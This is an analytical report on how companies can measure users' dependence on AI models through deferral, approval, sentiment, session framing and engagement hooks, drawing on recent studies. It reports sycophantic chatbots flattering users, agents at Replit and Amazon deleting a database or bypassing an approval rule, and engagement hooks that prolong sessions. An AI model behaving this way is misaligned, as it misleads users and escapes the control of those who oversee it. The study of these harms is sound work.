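Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave randomly chosen participants access to GPT-5 while they worked through 12 fraction problems. The model had the solutions, so participants could get one just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the model without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. People who had used the AI solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

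That gap may be overstated. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved too few of the first 12 problems, and the AI helped weaker participants pass that cutoff. In a second trial, they screened all 667 recruits with an unaided pretest. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. In both trials, the control group had also practised on its own while the AI group often hadn't, so some of the gap is skill the AI group failed to gain rather than skill it lost.

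In the second trial, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the control group. Participants chose how to use the AI, so differences in motivation could explain the gap, although the groups had done about equally well on the pretest.

*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in conversations about Connect Four and Othello puzzles. Participants solved one puzzle with an assistant and then one or two similar ones without it. Those who had asked directly for solutions tended to do worse alone (ρ = −0.22), and those who had explained their thinking to the assistant tended to do better (ρ = +0.36). These are only correlations, and fairly modest ones. They matter for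 product metrics because a classifier can detect both behaviours in ordinary conversations, which aren't followed by an unaided test.

The effect can outlast a single session. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a 2025 trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students. Students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did 48% better in maths practice, but 17% worse than the control group in an exam without it. Liu and colleagues note that a version designed to guide students through the work avoided some of this harm. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* uses nearly three years of logs from a commercial maths platform rather than an experiment. It relies on differences in how easily AI can do the problems and in whether students are supervised. An assistant company could use the same method wherever its users also do comparable work without AI.

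### Lost skill and earned trust

A user's deferral rate may rise over several months because she has learned that the assistant is good at her kind of question, or because she can no longer tell when it is wrong. To distinguish the two, the company has to measure deferral separately for right and wrong answers. The comparison below assumes that the assistant's accuracy and the difficulty of the questions stay constant. A company would have to check both, since models improve and people who trust an assistant may bring it harder problems.

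| Measure over several months | Earned trust | Lost skill |
|---|---|---|
| Overall deferral rate | Rises | Rises |
| Share of wrong answers accepted | Steady or falls | Rises |
| Accuracy of the user's own first answers | Steady or rises | Falls |
| Performance on similar tasks without help | Steady or rises | Falls |

The user's first answers need their own row because relative self-reliance can stay the same when users lose skill. Suppose that after a year the staff in Leeds are right about only 50 expenses at first, down from 65, while the assistant is still right about 80. Both are now right about 40 expenses and both wrong about 10. Only the staff are wrong about another 40, and only the assistant is wrong about the remaining 10. If the staff respond to disagreement exactly as before, relative AI reliance is still 90% and relative self-reliance still 80%. Yet they accept 88 answers,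 up from 85, and their final decisions are right 84 times, down from 89. Relative self-reliance doesn't show this decline because it counts only cases in which the user was right to begin with, and there are now fewer of them.

Losing this skill matters if the staff are still responsible for catching the assistant's mistakes. Otherwise, the loss may not matter much, as with mental arithmetic and the calculator.

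### Decisions without an answer key

No expert can mark an answer to "should I leave him?" as right or wrong. Acceptance is also a poor guide to what the person wants. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier research in which people accepted an AI's advice despite reservations about the system, and people who agreed with its conclusion looked less closely at its reasoning.

Sharma and colleagues found a group of Claude users who repeatedly asked for complete romantic messages, in conversations of 50 to more than 100 exchanges. Claude supplied the exact wording, the emojis and the timing, such as waiting three to four hours before replying. The users appeared to send the messages with little or no change and then came back for the next one, but the conversations don't show what they actually sent.

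Some users later told Claude they regretted it, writing "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition. Some also described arguments or rejections that had followed. Sharma and colleagues found signs that someone had acted against their own values on the assistant's guidance in 0.018% of conversations (about one in 5,500), which they regard as a lower bound. A log of copied answers would not distinguish these users from someone who copied a wedding toast and was delighted with it.

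Counting requests for direction doesn't solve the problem either. Sharma and colleagues rate an occasional "should I send this now?" as mild, a pattern of asking "what should I do" about significant matters as moderate, and handing over many decisions in different areas of life as severe. They also stress that deferring to someone is not harmful in itself. A person who follows an assistant's advice about a leaking pipe is no worse off for having deferred.

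It is more informative to measure the range of decisions users hand over and whether they can still make them alone. Participants in the study by Milton and colleagues delegated decisions about restaurants, work and health, and one felt a need to talk to a chatbot before making any decision. A classifier could track whether a user's requests are spreading into new areas of life. It could also track whether users still say what they are inclined to do before asking, though some people leave that out to save typing.

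A company has to ask users later to find out whether their decisions were good. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend judging reliance in such cases by its outcomes, days or weeks afterwards if necessary. A company could ask a sample of users after a month whether they still stand by what they did and whether it felt like their own choice. People tend to defend their past decisions, so the answers will probably understate regret, but a rise in regret from one version of the assistant to the next would still be informative.

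### Approving what an agent does

Accepting an agent's answer often means pressing a button that lets the agent act. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analysed 695 public incidents involving AI systems with varying degrees of autonomy. They cite earlier research showing that people whose job is to check automated recommendations come to accept them without real scrutiny, and that the better a system performs, the less prepared its supervisor is to take over. In some of the incidents, supervision had lapsed while the agent was still working as expected.

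An approval rate of 99% could therefore come from an excellent agent or from a user who has stopped reading. The time users take to approve an action helps distinguish the two. Someone who approves a 400-line code change in two seconds hasn't read it, although she may plan to test it later. The company can also log whether users open the details of a proposed action, and how often they later reverse actions they approved. With users' consent, it could occasionally insert a harmless request that plainly contradicts their instructions and count how many approve it.

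Changes to the product can distort these figures. If an agent stops asking permission for trivial actions, the remaining requests are riskier, and careful users should refuse more of them. A 99% approval rate is therefore more worrying after such a change than before it.

Approval records also omit whatever the agent does without asking. In July 2025, a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a founder's production database during a freeze on changes, and he found out afterwards. The same year, Amazon's agent Kiro bypassed a rule requiring two people to approve changes to live systems, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Incident reports can't show how often users approve actions without reading them, because they cover only cases that went wrong and seldom describe the interaction in detail. The companies that run the agents are much better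 placed to measure this, because their software displays each request and can record how long it stayed on the screen.

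## Sentiment change: ratings, mood and the wish to return

A user may accept an answer that annoys her, or reject one and still close the app in a better mood. Companies therefore also try to record how people feel, and they could use the word "sentiment" for any of four measures:

- a rating of one answer, such as a thumbs-up
- the change in mood within a session, from start to finish
- mood at the start of successive sessions
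- well-being over weeks, from questionnaires on matters such as loneliness and anxiety

Ratings and mood gains within a session are the easiest to collect, but both can rise whether an assistant is helping someone or making him dependent. Suppose a man rates his mood from 0 to 100 each time he opens and closes an assistant. In January he typically arrives at 60 and leaves at 66. By March he arrives at 45 and leaves at 60. His average gain per session has grown from 6 points to 15, although he now feels worse both before and after. He may have lost his job in February and found the assistant a comfort. Or he may have stopped seeing his friends to talk to it, so each session relieves loneliness that earlier sessions helped cause. In both cases the gain is 15 points and he would probably press thumbs-up. Some of the gain might have come without an assistant, since low moods tend to lift.

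His mood at the start of each session would show the fall from 60 to 45. But he chooses when to open the app. If he starts saving it for bad days, his average starting mood will fall even if his life is no worse, and it will rise if he starts bringing the app good news. A company could avoid this problem by asking about mood at random times of day or by sending well-being questionnaires on fixed dates. Many other things affect well-being over a month, so the questionnaires are most useful for comparing randomly chosen groups, as Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did for loneliness in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*.

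### Why people rate harmful answers highly

Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 interactions that Claude users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They assessed each for three kinds of "disempowerment potential", which were that the user might come to hold false beliefs, let Claude make their moral judgments, or let Claude make decisions that depend on their values. For all three kinds, interactions with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the overall average.

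They also looked at conversations with signs that the harm had actually happened. Thumbs-up ratings were again above average where users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. They were well below average where users had acted or judged against their own values, and those users often expressed regret. Ratings therefore seem to fall mainly once the user has noticed the harm. A user who thinks Claude has helped him uncover a plot against him, for example, has good reason to rate the conversation highly.

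The pattern was similar in every subject area, so it can't be fully explained by people rating conversations about relationships more generously than those about spreadsheets. But each rating covered a whole conversation, only some users leave ratings, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a different reply. Disempowerment potential also differs from dependence. Still, the finding shows that a high rating doesn't rule out harm.

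Experiments can show how similar people rate different replies. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a single reply. In the other, 800 participants recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done.

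After the live conversation, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot were more convinced they had been right (by 1.03 points on a seven-point scale) and less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship (by 0.49 points). They also rated its answers 0.46 points higher, trusted it more, and were more willing to return to it with similar questions (by 0.61 points). A company that chose between the two chatbots based on users' ratings or willingness to return would have picked the sycophantic one.

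Low ratings are not reassuring either. In one of the experiments with imagined disputes, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Those who thought it came from an AI trusted it less and rated it lower, but sycophantic replies shifted both groups' judgments by about the same amount.

The claim about dependence in the title of Cheng and colleagues' paper goes beyond what their experiments measured, which was a stated intention to return after one exchange. People would also return to a good adviser. The comparison chatbot disapproved of the user's behaviour, so the results don't show how much of the difference between the two chatbots came from users liking agreement and how much from disliking criticism. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

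Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, randomly assigned 1,364 participants to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. People with the sycophantic chatbot felt better after their conversations than people with the neutral one, but reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). Both groups spent about the same amount of time with other people, so a count of social hours would not have shown the difference.

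That difference is small, and the researchers had registered the measure as exploratory. Still, it shows mood after a session and satisfaction over weeks moving in opposite directions within one randomised trial. In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles briefly and choose one to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to.

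### Four weeks with a warmer or colder chatbot

Psychologists distinguish liking something (the pleasure it gives) from wanting it (the drive to seek it out or continue). The two usually go together, but in gambling and drug addiction people can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues tested whether a chatbot that tries to befriend its users could separate liking from wanting in the same way (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2025).

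Kirk and colleagues varied how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship. They trained a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that makes a language model warmer when added to the numbers it uses internally to represent text, and colder when subtracted. They used five settings, from −1 to +1, on Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. At the top setting, the model joked, claimed feelings and life experiences, and showed personal investment in the user. At the bottom, it was formal and impersonal. Written instructions could have produced similar behaviour, but users can talk a model out of its instructions. In simulated conversations, a request to talk like close friends, for example, shifted instructed models by about four points on a ten-point scale but barely moved strongly steered models.

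The main trial enrolled 2,028 UK adults, of whom 1,820 finished. Participants talked to their assigned version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned them to discuss either emotional topics or UK policy, and to use a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations. A separate group of 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey after a month without further contact. The researchers did not randomise people between the one-session and four-week studies, so comparisons between the two studies are weaker than comparisons within either.

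The table compares the two warm settings with the two cold ones in the four-week trial. Differences are in points out of 100, except those for health, which are in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people's scores vary.

| Measure | Warm minus cold | Over the four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +11 in the first session | Fell to +4 by the twentieth |
| How helpful it was | +0.2, could be chance | Stable |
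| Mood after a conversation, adjusted for mood before | +2.5 on average | Declined with warm versions |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 on average | Rose for everyone, faster with warm versions |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 at the end | Compared with answers before the trial |
| Emotional health | 0.00 SD at the end | No detectable effect |
| Social health | +0.04 SD at the end, could be chance | No detectable effect |

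A company that compared a warm and a cold version of an assistant after one session would overestimate the warm version's lasting advantage in engagement almost threefold. About half of the later narrowing in the gap came from people tiring of the warm versions, whose ratings fell by 0.17 points per session, and the rest from people growing to like the cold ones, whose ratings rose by 0.19 points per session. Short tests therefore undervalue a cold assistant as well as overvaluing a warm one.

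Engagement, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked at the moderately warm setting of +0.5. Kirk and colleagues estimated that the median model released in 2025 corresponded to a setting of about +0.28. If engagement and attachment also peak together in other products, a company that adjusts warmth only for engagement would end up close to the setting that produces the most attachment, even if it never measured attachment.

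The evidence that wanting grew is weaker than the evidence that liking faded. Kirk and colleagues measured wanting mainly by agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so the end of the study may explain some of it. The extra growth with warm versions was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045). The evidence for the average difference of 6 points between warm and cold versions is much stronger.

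They also measured behaviour. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down, and let them either finish at once or spend extra time saying goodbye for no extra pay. After four weeks, 44% chose to say goodbye, and the odds were about twice as high as after a single session. But the average rate did not differ significantly between warm and cold versions, partly because many people with the coldest version also stayed. Participants were paid to turn up, so the trial couldn't measure whether they would come back unasked, which is the most obvious sign of wanting.

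The well-being results come from standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general well-being. The margin of error for warmth's effect on emotional health ran from −0.05 to +0.05 SD, so any average benefit or harm over the month was probably very small. People who discussed emotional topics ended up with slightly worse emotional health, by 0.06 SD, than those who debated policy. In a non-randomised comparison with the single-session group, the policy group had improved and the emotional group had not changed, which suggests a missed benefit more than direct harm.

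### Who wanted more and liked less

Averages can hide a minority who are becoming dependent, so Kirk and colleagues also classified participants individually. They estimated each person's trend in liking, from daily ratings of how likeable and engaging the chatbot was, and in wanting, from weekly reports of sadness that the conversations were over. They then grouped people only by whether each trend went up or down. The group with falling liking and rising wanting, which they called "decoupled dependency", contained 23.0% of participants.

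That rule puts everyone in one of four groups, however small the changes, so a participant whose liking falls slightly and whose sadness rises slightly counts as a dependency case. If both trends were pure noise, with rises and falls equally likely, 25% of people would be in each group. In the trial, liking fell for 41.1% of participants and wanting rose for 68.2%. If the two were unrelated, 28.0% of participants (41.1% × 68.2%) would be in the dependency group. The last column below gives the same calculation for every group.

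| Liking | Wanting | Share of participants | Share expected if liking and wanting were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | 45.2% | 40.2% |
| Falls | Falls | 18.1% | 13.1% |
| Rises | Falls | 13.8% | 18.8% |
| Falls | Rises | 23.0% | 28.0% |

The dependency group is smaller than would be expected by chance, because liking and wanting tended to move together. The method for estimating trends also distorts the result by pulling each person's trend towards the average for all participants. This is sensible when each person gave only four weekly answers about sadness, but average sadness was rising, so people with no clear trend were likely to be classed as wanting more. The 23.0% therefore can't be read as the share of users who were becoming dependent.

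The comparison between versions is more informative, because the same rule applied to everyone and chance should misclassify about as many people in each randomised group. Kirk and colleagues estimated that one additional person would show the dependency pattern for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, a difference of about 4.3 percentage points (1/23). Together with the reported odds ratio of 1.28, that implies rates of roughly 21% with cold versions and 25% with warm ones.

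The estimate is imprecise. A one-sided test gave p = 0.025, so the usual 95% margin of error runs from about one extra case in 12 people to practically none. A larger contrast gave a clearer result. People who discussed emotional topics with a warm version had one extra case for every 11 people, compared with those who discussed policy with a cold one (p = 0.002). In both estimates, an "extra case" is a person whose trends pointed in those two directions. Kirk and colleagues did not establish that these people had trouble stopping or had neglected anything else in their lives.

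### A decoupling rate that a company could log

A company could turn this idea into a better metric by requiring changes that are too large to be noise. For each user who answers its surveys, it would average liking and wanting over the first two weeks of an eight-week period and again over the last two. ΔL is then the change in liking and ΔW the change in wanting:

Decoupling rate = users with ΔL below −c and ΔW above +d ÷ all users with both measures

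The cutoffs c and d are the smallest changes that count. The company could set them by surveying some people twice within a few days, to learn how much answers vary when little has happened. Suppose it sets each cutoff so that 10% of users would pass it through noise alone. If the errors in the two measures are unrelated, about 10% × 10% = 1% of users would land in the decoupled group by chance, compared with 25% under the rule based only on direction. An observed rate of 4% would then be worth investigating.

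A company can measure wanting partly from its logs because, unlike Kirk and colleagues, it can see who comes back without a reminder or a payment. The number of unprompted sessions is probably a better measure than their length. In the survey by Milton and colleagues, young adults who called themselves dependent differed from the others in how often they used chatbots, but not significantly in how long their sessions were. The rest of the data has to come from surveys.

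| What to ask | When | Why |
|---|---|---|
| How pleasant was this conversation? | After a random sample of sessions | Measures liking |
| How useful was it? | After the same sessions | Distinguishes a dull but useful tool from one that no longer helps |
| How do you feel right now? | Before and after those sessions, and at random times | Shows mood gains and whether mood is falling between sessions |
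| Do you feel an urge to use it, and would you be restless without it? | Every two weeks | Measures wanting |
| Standard questionnaires on loneliness, anxiety and well-being | At the start and after eight weeks | Shows whether life outside the app is getting better or worse |

*How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) contains ready-made statements about wanting, such as one about having to use an AI companion more and more "to get the same pleasure from it". It directly covers wanting more while liking less, so it could serve as a check on the calculated rate. Its wording suits companion apps, but a general-purpose assistant would need a version that also makes sense to users who mostly write code.

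The usefulness question helps identify innocent explanations for decoupling. A trainee accountant may open an assistant far more often in tax season and enjoy it far less. If she also finds it more useful than before, her deadlines probably explain the change. A more worrying case is someone who feels a growing urge to open the app but enjoys it less, finds it no more useful and is no happier after eight weeks. Enjoyment also tends to fade once a product is no longer new, so the company should compare decoupling rates between randomly assigned versions over the same weeks, rather than between new and old users.

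A large company could run a study large enough to measure this. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference like the one between 21% and 25%, it would need about 1,700 people per version to complete the surveys. Getting honest and complete answers is harder. People who have given up on the product seldom answer questions inside it, so the company would have to contact them by email. Each survey request could also remind people to open the app, so the company would have to send the same number to users of every version.

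Even if measured well, the decoupling rate would miss people who become dependent on an assistant while enjoying it more and more. They would fall into Kirk and colleagues' largest group, the 45.2% whose liking and wanting both rose, along with people who had simply found something they liked. Ratings and mood would not distinguish these two kinds of users, so the company would have to find out how they manage without the assistant.

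## Session framing: what users say they come for

Users sometimes volunteer how they would manage without the assistant. A remark such as "I have nobody else to tell" gives the company information that ratings and visit counts don't. Companies can look for such remarks by labelling session framing, meaning how a conversation presents its purpose and the assistant's role.

A user's purpose and the role they give the assistant can vary separately. A log of topics would record the following three conversations as "family", although the assistant has a different role in each. A man who asks an assistant to shorten a text message to his sister is using it as a tool. If he asks whether he should forgive her after a quarrel, he is treating it as an adviser. If he writes that he can't discuss the quarrel with anyone else, it has become his sole confidant.

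About 15% of ChatGPT conversations seek life advice, and nearly half of those concern relationships and other interpersonal problems, according to an internal document that an OpenAI employee gave to The New York Times. *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the newspaper's report of 29 November 2026 and notes that OpenAI has not published the figure. That puts interpersonal problems at roughly 7% of conversations. A year earlier, WBUR (2025) reported that researchers had put relationship advice and personal feelings at 1.9%. People may have started confiding more, or the two analyses may have used different categories.

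Even an exact count of life-advice conversations wouldn't measure dependence. One man in the Times report has ChatGPT and Claude polish his dating profile and interpret messages from his dates. A psychotherapist in Portugal uploads transcripts of client sessions to ChatGPT to review her own work, so her conversations may be full of her clients' distress.

### How a classifier assigns the labels

Sharma and colleagues gave their rating model definitions and examples for labelling the role a user gave Claude. On their scale for treating the assistant as an authority, "you're the expert on this" is mild, "you know better than me" is moderate, and "I submit to your wisdom completely" is severe. Asking "What do you think?" doesn't count, because it requests an opinion without placing the assistant above the user.

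The model then wrote short descriptions of the relevant conversations, and software grouped similar descriptions so that the researchers could study roles without reading the chats. Among users who treated Claude as an authority, its most common role was expert, mentor or adviser. Among those with a strong attachment to it, its most common roles were substitute therapist and romantic partner.

The researchers defined the four levels of their reliance and dependency scale as follows:

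| Level | Meaning | Example from the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | The assistant is one resource among many, and the user functions normally without it | Someone with a good case for a raise wants help with talking points for a performance review |
| Mild | The user shows early signs of reliance, such as habitual checking, but no significant dysfunction | A medical student feels "weird" studying alone and worries because the assistant won't be there in the exam |
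| Moderate | The user has difficulty functioning without the assistant and takes most problems to it first | Someone returns three times in a day about a conflict with their boss, after trying journaling and talking to their partner |
| Severe | The user cannot function without the assistant and has little or no other support | Someone sends over 60 messages in several hours, asking whether to get out of bed, what to wear and whether to eat |

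The rating depends mainly on how often signs of dependence recur and how much is at stake. One sign every five to ten messages indicates a clear problem, while fewer than one every 20 messages generally isn't a pattern. The model then adjusts for explicit statements of dependence and for the loss of other support. A single acute crisis can still count as severe if the user refuses all other help.

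Several of the examples describe behaviour over months, such as a user discussing a relationship in 15 to 20 conversations. A classifier limited to single conversations can recognise such a history only if the user mentions it, as some do. In one of the "mild" examples, a user says that checking emails with the assistant began at work and has spread to everything.

Sharma and colleagues also examined 3,850 conversations with moderate or severe reliance to see what other support users had. Most users had some human support but felt that it left gaps. In about a quarter of the conversations, users had no other support, were estranged from it, or had rejected it. So even in this group, the assistant was not most users' only confidant.

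### From tool to confidant over a user's history

A company that links a user's sessions can look directly for a change in the assistant's role, though this means monitoring intimate conversations more closely. For example, it could label each of the user's sessions and record whether she mentions another source of help when she asks for advice or confides in the assistant.

| Month | Sessions | Tool | Adviser | Confidant | Adviser and confidant sessions that mention other help |
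|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 20 | 18 | 2 | 0 | 2 of 2 |
| April | 20 | 12 | 6 | 2 | 6 of 8 |
| July | 20 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 2 of 15 |

Marta had 20 sessions each month, so her frequency of use did not change. In January she mostly wanted help with spreadsheets. In April she asked whether to take a new job and mentioned that her sister was in favour. By July she was describing her evenings to the assistant and hardly mentioned anyone else.

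A death in the family could produce the same table. The company would learn more by checking whether Marta goes back to using the assistant for spreadsheets as the crisis eases. The last column is weak evidence, because people don't list their friends each time they ask for advice. It would be stronger evidence if she said the assistant is the only one who understands her. The company should also check whether she began confiding on her own or after the assistant had started inviting her to.

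When users become more candid, it can look as if their lives have changed. Sharma and colleagues applied the same classifiers to a year of conversations that users had rated, and found that signs of vulnerability became more common. They couldn't determine whether users had become more vulnerable or more comfortable disclosing it, or whether different people were leaving ratings. Marta, too, may have been lonely in January but not felt able to say so until July.

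### Why recurring patterns matter more than single remarks

Nguyen and colleagues started with 155 transcripts from 130 users of Character.AI and Replika, and removed 41 that consisted entirely of role-play. Five researchers coded the remaining 114 for 14 behaviours related to overreliance. At least one of these behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, but in only 9.8% of users' turns. The median affected conversation had four such turns, and five conversations accounted for 61% of all such turns.

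Counting a conversation as affected after a single instance makes long conversations look worse, because they offer more chances for one to appear. The affected conversations averaged 127 user turns, and the others 85. Automatic labels add to the problem. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of turns and its errors are independent, a harmless conversation with 50 user turns has a 39% chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Requiring three flags reduces the chance of wrongly counting that conversation to about 1.4%.

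Many individual remarks also mean little. The most common behaviour, treating the AI as a genuine companion, appeared in 58 of the 72 affected conversations. One user, for example, asked a character about its "life as a spy". Nguyen and colleagues argue that such behaviour is more informative when it recurs alongside dependence, deference, exclusivity or distress. One woman's remarks are more worrying together than any of them would be alone. She confided in a character about her boyfriend, felt she had nobody else to turn to, and told the character she would hold it responsible if the couple broke up and things went badly.

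The link between recurring behaviour and harm is less certain. Nguyen and colleagues found harm in only 12 conversations (10.5%), and their data can't show whether the recurring behaviour caused it. Their list of harms included "dependency" and "attachment", so some of the overlap between overreliance and harm follows from the definitions.

The researchers also tested whether three open models (Gemma 4, Kimi 2.6 and GLM 4.7) could detect the behaviours. For each turn, the model received up to five turns before and after it as context. Detection was satisfactory for 12 of the 14 behaviours with at least one combination of model and instructions. This probably overstates how well the method would work on new users, because the researchers picked the best combination using the same conversations they tested it on.

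The models failed to detect two behaviours: compulsive return and users saying they don't need to talk to other people. Both are close to the core of dependence, but the data contained only one example of compulsive return and five of the other behaviour, and the models missed all six. The human coders also agreed least about compulsive return. A company would do better to look for it in session times and surveys, as Nguyen and colleagues suggest for compulsive use generally.

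### Finding a rare sign among millions of users

In the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, one in five examples showed signs of dependence. Such signs are much rarer in everyday use, so a classifier that did well in these tests could still produce mostly false alarms there.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI wrote a guide that distinguishes healthy engagement from worrying patterns, such as exclusive attachment at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations, then estimated how common those patterns were in real use. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* put the number of such users at 1.2 million.

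Suppose the true share is 0.15%, and a classifier has 95% sensitivity (it flags 95% of attached users) and 99% specificity (it correctly leaves 99% of other users unflagged). Among a million users, the results would be:

| | Attached | Not attached | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged | 1,425 | 9,985 | 11,410 |

Only 1,425 of the 11,410 flags are correct, or about one in eight. If the company reported the share of users flagged, it would overstate prevalence at 1.1%, more than seven times the true figure.

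Such a classifier would flag about 1% of users even if nobody was attached, so OpenAI's 0.15% can't be its uncorrected output. OpenAI must have used a more specific classifier or corrected for false positives. It acknowledges that it accepts some false positives to catch more real cases, and that small differences in measurement can change the result substantially. Its statement doesn't give error rates for the estimate.

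A company that knows its classifier's error rates can correct for them:

True share = (share flagged − false positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false positive rate)

In the example, the false positive rate is 1%, so the true share is (1.141% − 1%) ÷ (95% − 1%) = 0.15%. But the correction is very sensitive to that rate. If the company believed the rate was 0.9%, it would calculate a true share of 0.26%, and if it believed 1.1%, it would get 0.04%. To measure the false positive rate to within 0.1 percentage points, people would have to check about 38,000 users who are not attached.

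False flags also make real changes harder to see. If a new version of the assistant doubled the true share of attached users from 0.15% to 0.30%, the flagged share would rise only from 1.14% to 1.28%, which the team might dismiss as noise.

A second check on flagged users would help. If another classifier had the same error rates but made independent mistakes, 93% of the users flagged by both would be attached. The mistakes are unlikely to be independent, though, since both classifiers may well misclassify the same love scene. Human reviewers could check a sample of flagged users, but they would also need to check some unflagged users to estimate how many cases the classifier had missed.

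OpenAI also tested how ChatGPT responds to users who show signs of emotional reliance. On more than 1,000 difficult test conversations, an automated grader judged 97% of the updated GPT-5's responses compliant with the company's guidelines, compared with 50% for the previous version. Clinicians found 42% fewer undesirable answers from the updated GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o. Clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time across OpenAI's mental-health evaluations, so the 97% measures compliance with OpenAI's guidelines more than with any settled professional standard.

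OpenAI said it would include emotional reliance in its standard safety tests for future models. These tests can catch a model that encourages exclusive attachment, but they don't measure how many users become attached. That number could grow even if every test response were ideal. OpenAI also warned that later prevalence figures may not be directly comparable with earlier ones, because its definitions and methods will change.

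### Whether the labels are stable

A classifier may also give the same conversation different labels on different runs. Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska (2026), in *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?*, had three models assess 552 segments of Polish call-centre conversations four times each on 213 measures, including emotion, engagement and communication style. For each measure, they calculated a reliability score, which is close to 1 when most of the variation comes from differences between segments and close to 0 when most comes from differences between runs.

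Only 31 of the 213 measures had excellent reliability (at least 0.9) on single runs in all three models. Averaging four runs raised the number to 89, because random errors partly cancel out. A measure with a reliability of 0.5 on one run, for instance, reaches 0.8 with four. Simple measures such as counts and lengths were generally more stable than those that required interpretation. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, single-run reliability averaged 0.99 for measures of engagement but 0.45 for measures of emotional tone.

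Averaging did less to make the models agree with one another. Of the 89 measures that were stable after averaging, only 19 had nearly identical values in all three models. If a company replaces its classifier in March, an apparent rise in confidant sessions that month may come from the new classifier. The company could check by running both classifiers on the same conversations.

The material came from only 15 calls, and the models were already old by 2026, so the exact proportions may not apply to current classifiers or to written chats. Consistent labels also aren't necessarily accurate, since a classifier can make the same mistake every time. Still, a company that labels sessions automatically should repeat the labelling on a sample before it interprets small changes. It should be especially careful about judging an individual user from a single run.

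### When the user is playing a part

Role-play causes classifier errors that running the classifier again won't remove. A novelist testing dialogue may write "I can't live without you" several times in an evening, and a classifier may label it a sincere confession each time. If 2% of users write romantic role-play and the classifier mislabels a tenth of them as sincere, it will wrongly flag 0.2% of all users, which is more than the 0.15% OpenAI estimated to be attached.

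The instructions that Sharma and colleagues gave their classifier exclude role-play from reliance and dependency, but role-play still caused problems on other scales. Their authority scale was meant to identify users who placed Claude above themselves, but it also flagged users who did the reverse, for example by requiring Claude to call them "Master". This was the second most common kind of role among conversations flagged for authority, although the instructions said to rate it "none".

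Nguyen and colleagues removed role-play by hand but kept transcripts that mixed it with ordinary conversation. One of the 12 conversations in which they found harm centres on a fictional break-up with a character playing the user's former partner. The user's jealousy may have been real, part of the story, or both, and the transcript alone may not show which.

Excluding all fiction would cause the opposite error. Sharma and colleagues describe long role-plays about characters in severe distress. During these, two users briefly disclosed real distress or said they were using the story to work through trauma. A company could label conversations as fictional, sincere or unclear, and report the rate of dependence with and without the unclear ones. It could also ask a sample of users what they meant.

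How certain the company needs to be about a label depends on how it uses the label. Some false flags are tolerable when it compares two randomly assigned versions of an assistant, but they matter more when a flag changes how the assistant treats someone. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a false alarm could disrupt a relationship that the user finds supportive, and argue that more intrusive responses should require stronger evidence. For example, asking whether the user is writing fiction requires less certainty than cutting off access.

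## What the assistant does to prolong or repeat a session

A company has a complete record of what its assistant wrote, but it can only guess at much of what its users feel and do. Some of the assistant's messages contain engagement hooks, which are things an assistant says or does, without being asked, to prolong a session or bring the user back. If a user writes "goodnight" and the assistant replies "You're leaving already?", the company can identify the hook from the log without knowing how the user felt.

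Hooks are more direct evidence than visit counts of whether the assistant causes dependence, because they are part of the product itself. The company can remove a hook for randomly chosen users and see whether they leave sooner. If they do, the hook was keeping them in the conversation. Showing that the extra time makes people dependent would take a longer study.

### Replies to a goodbye

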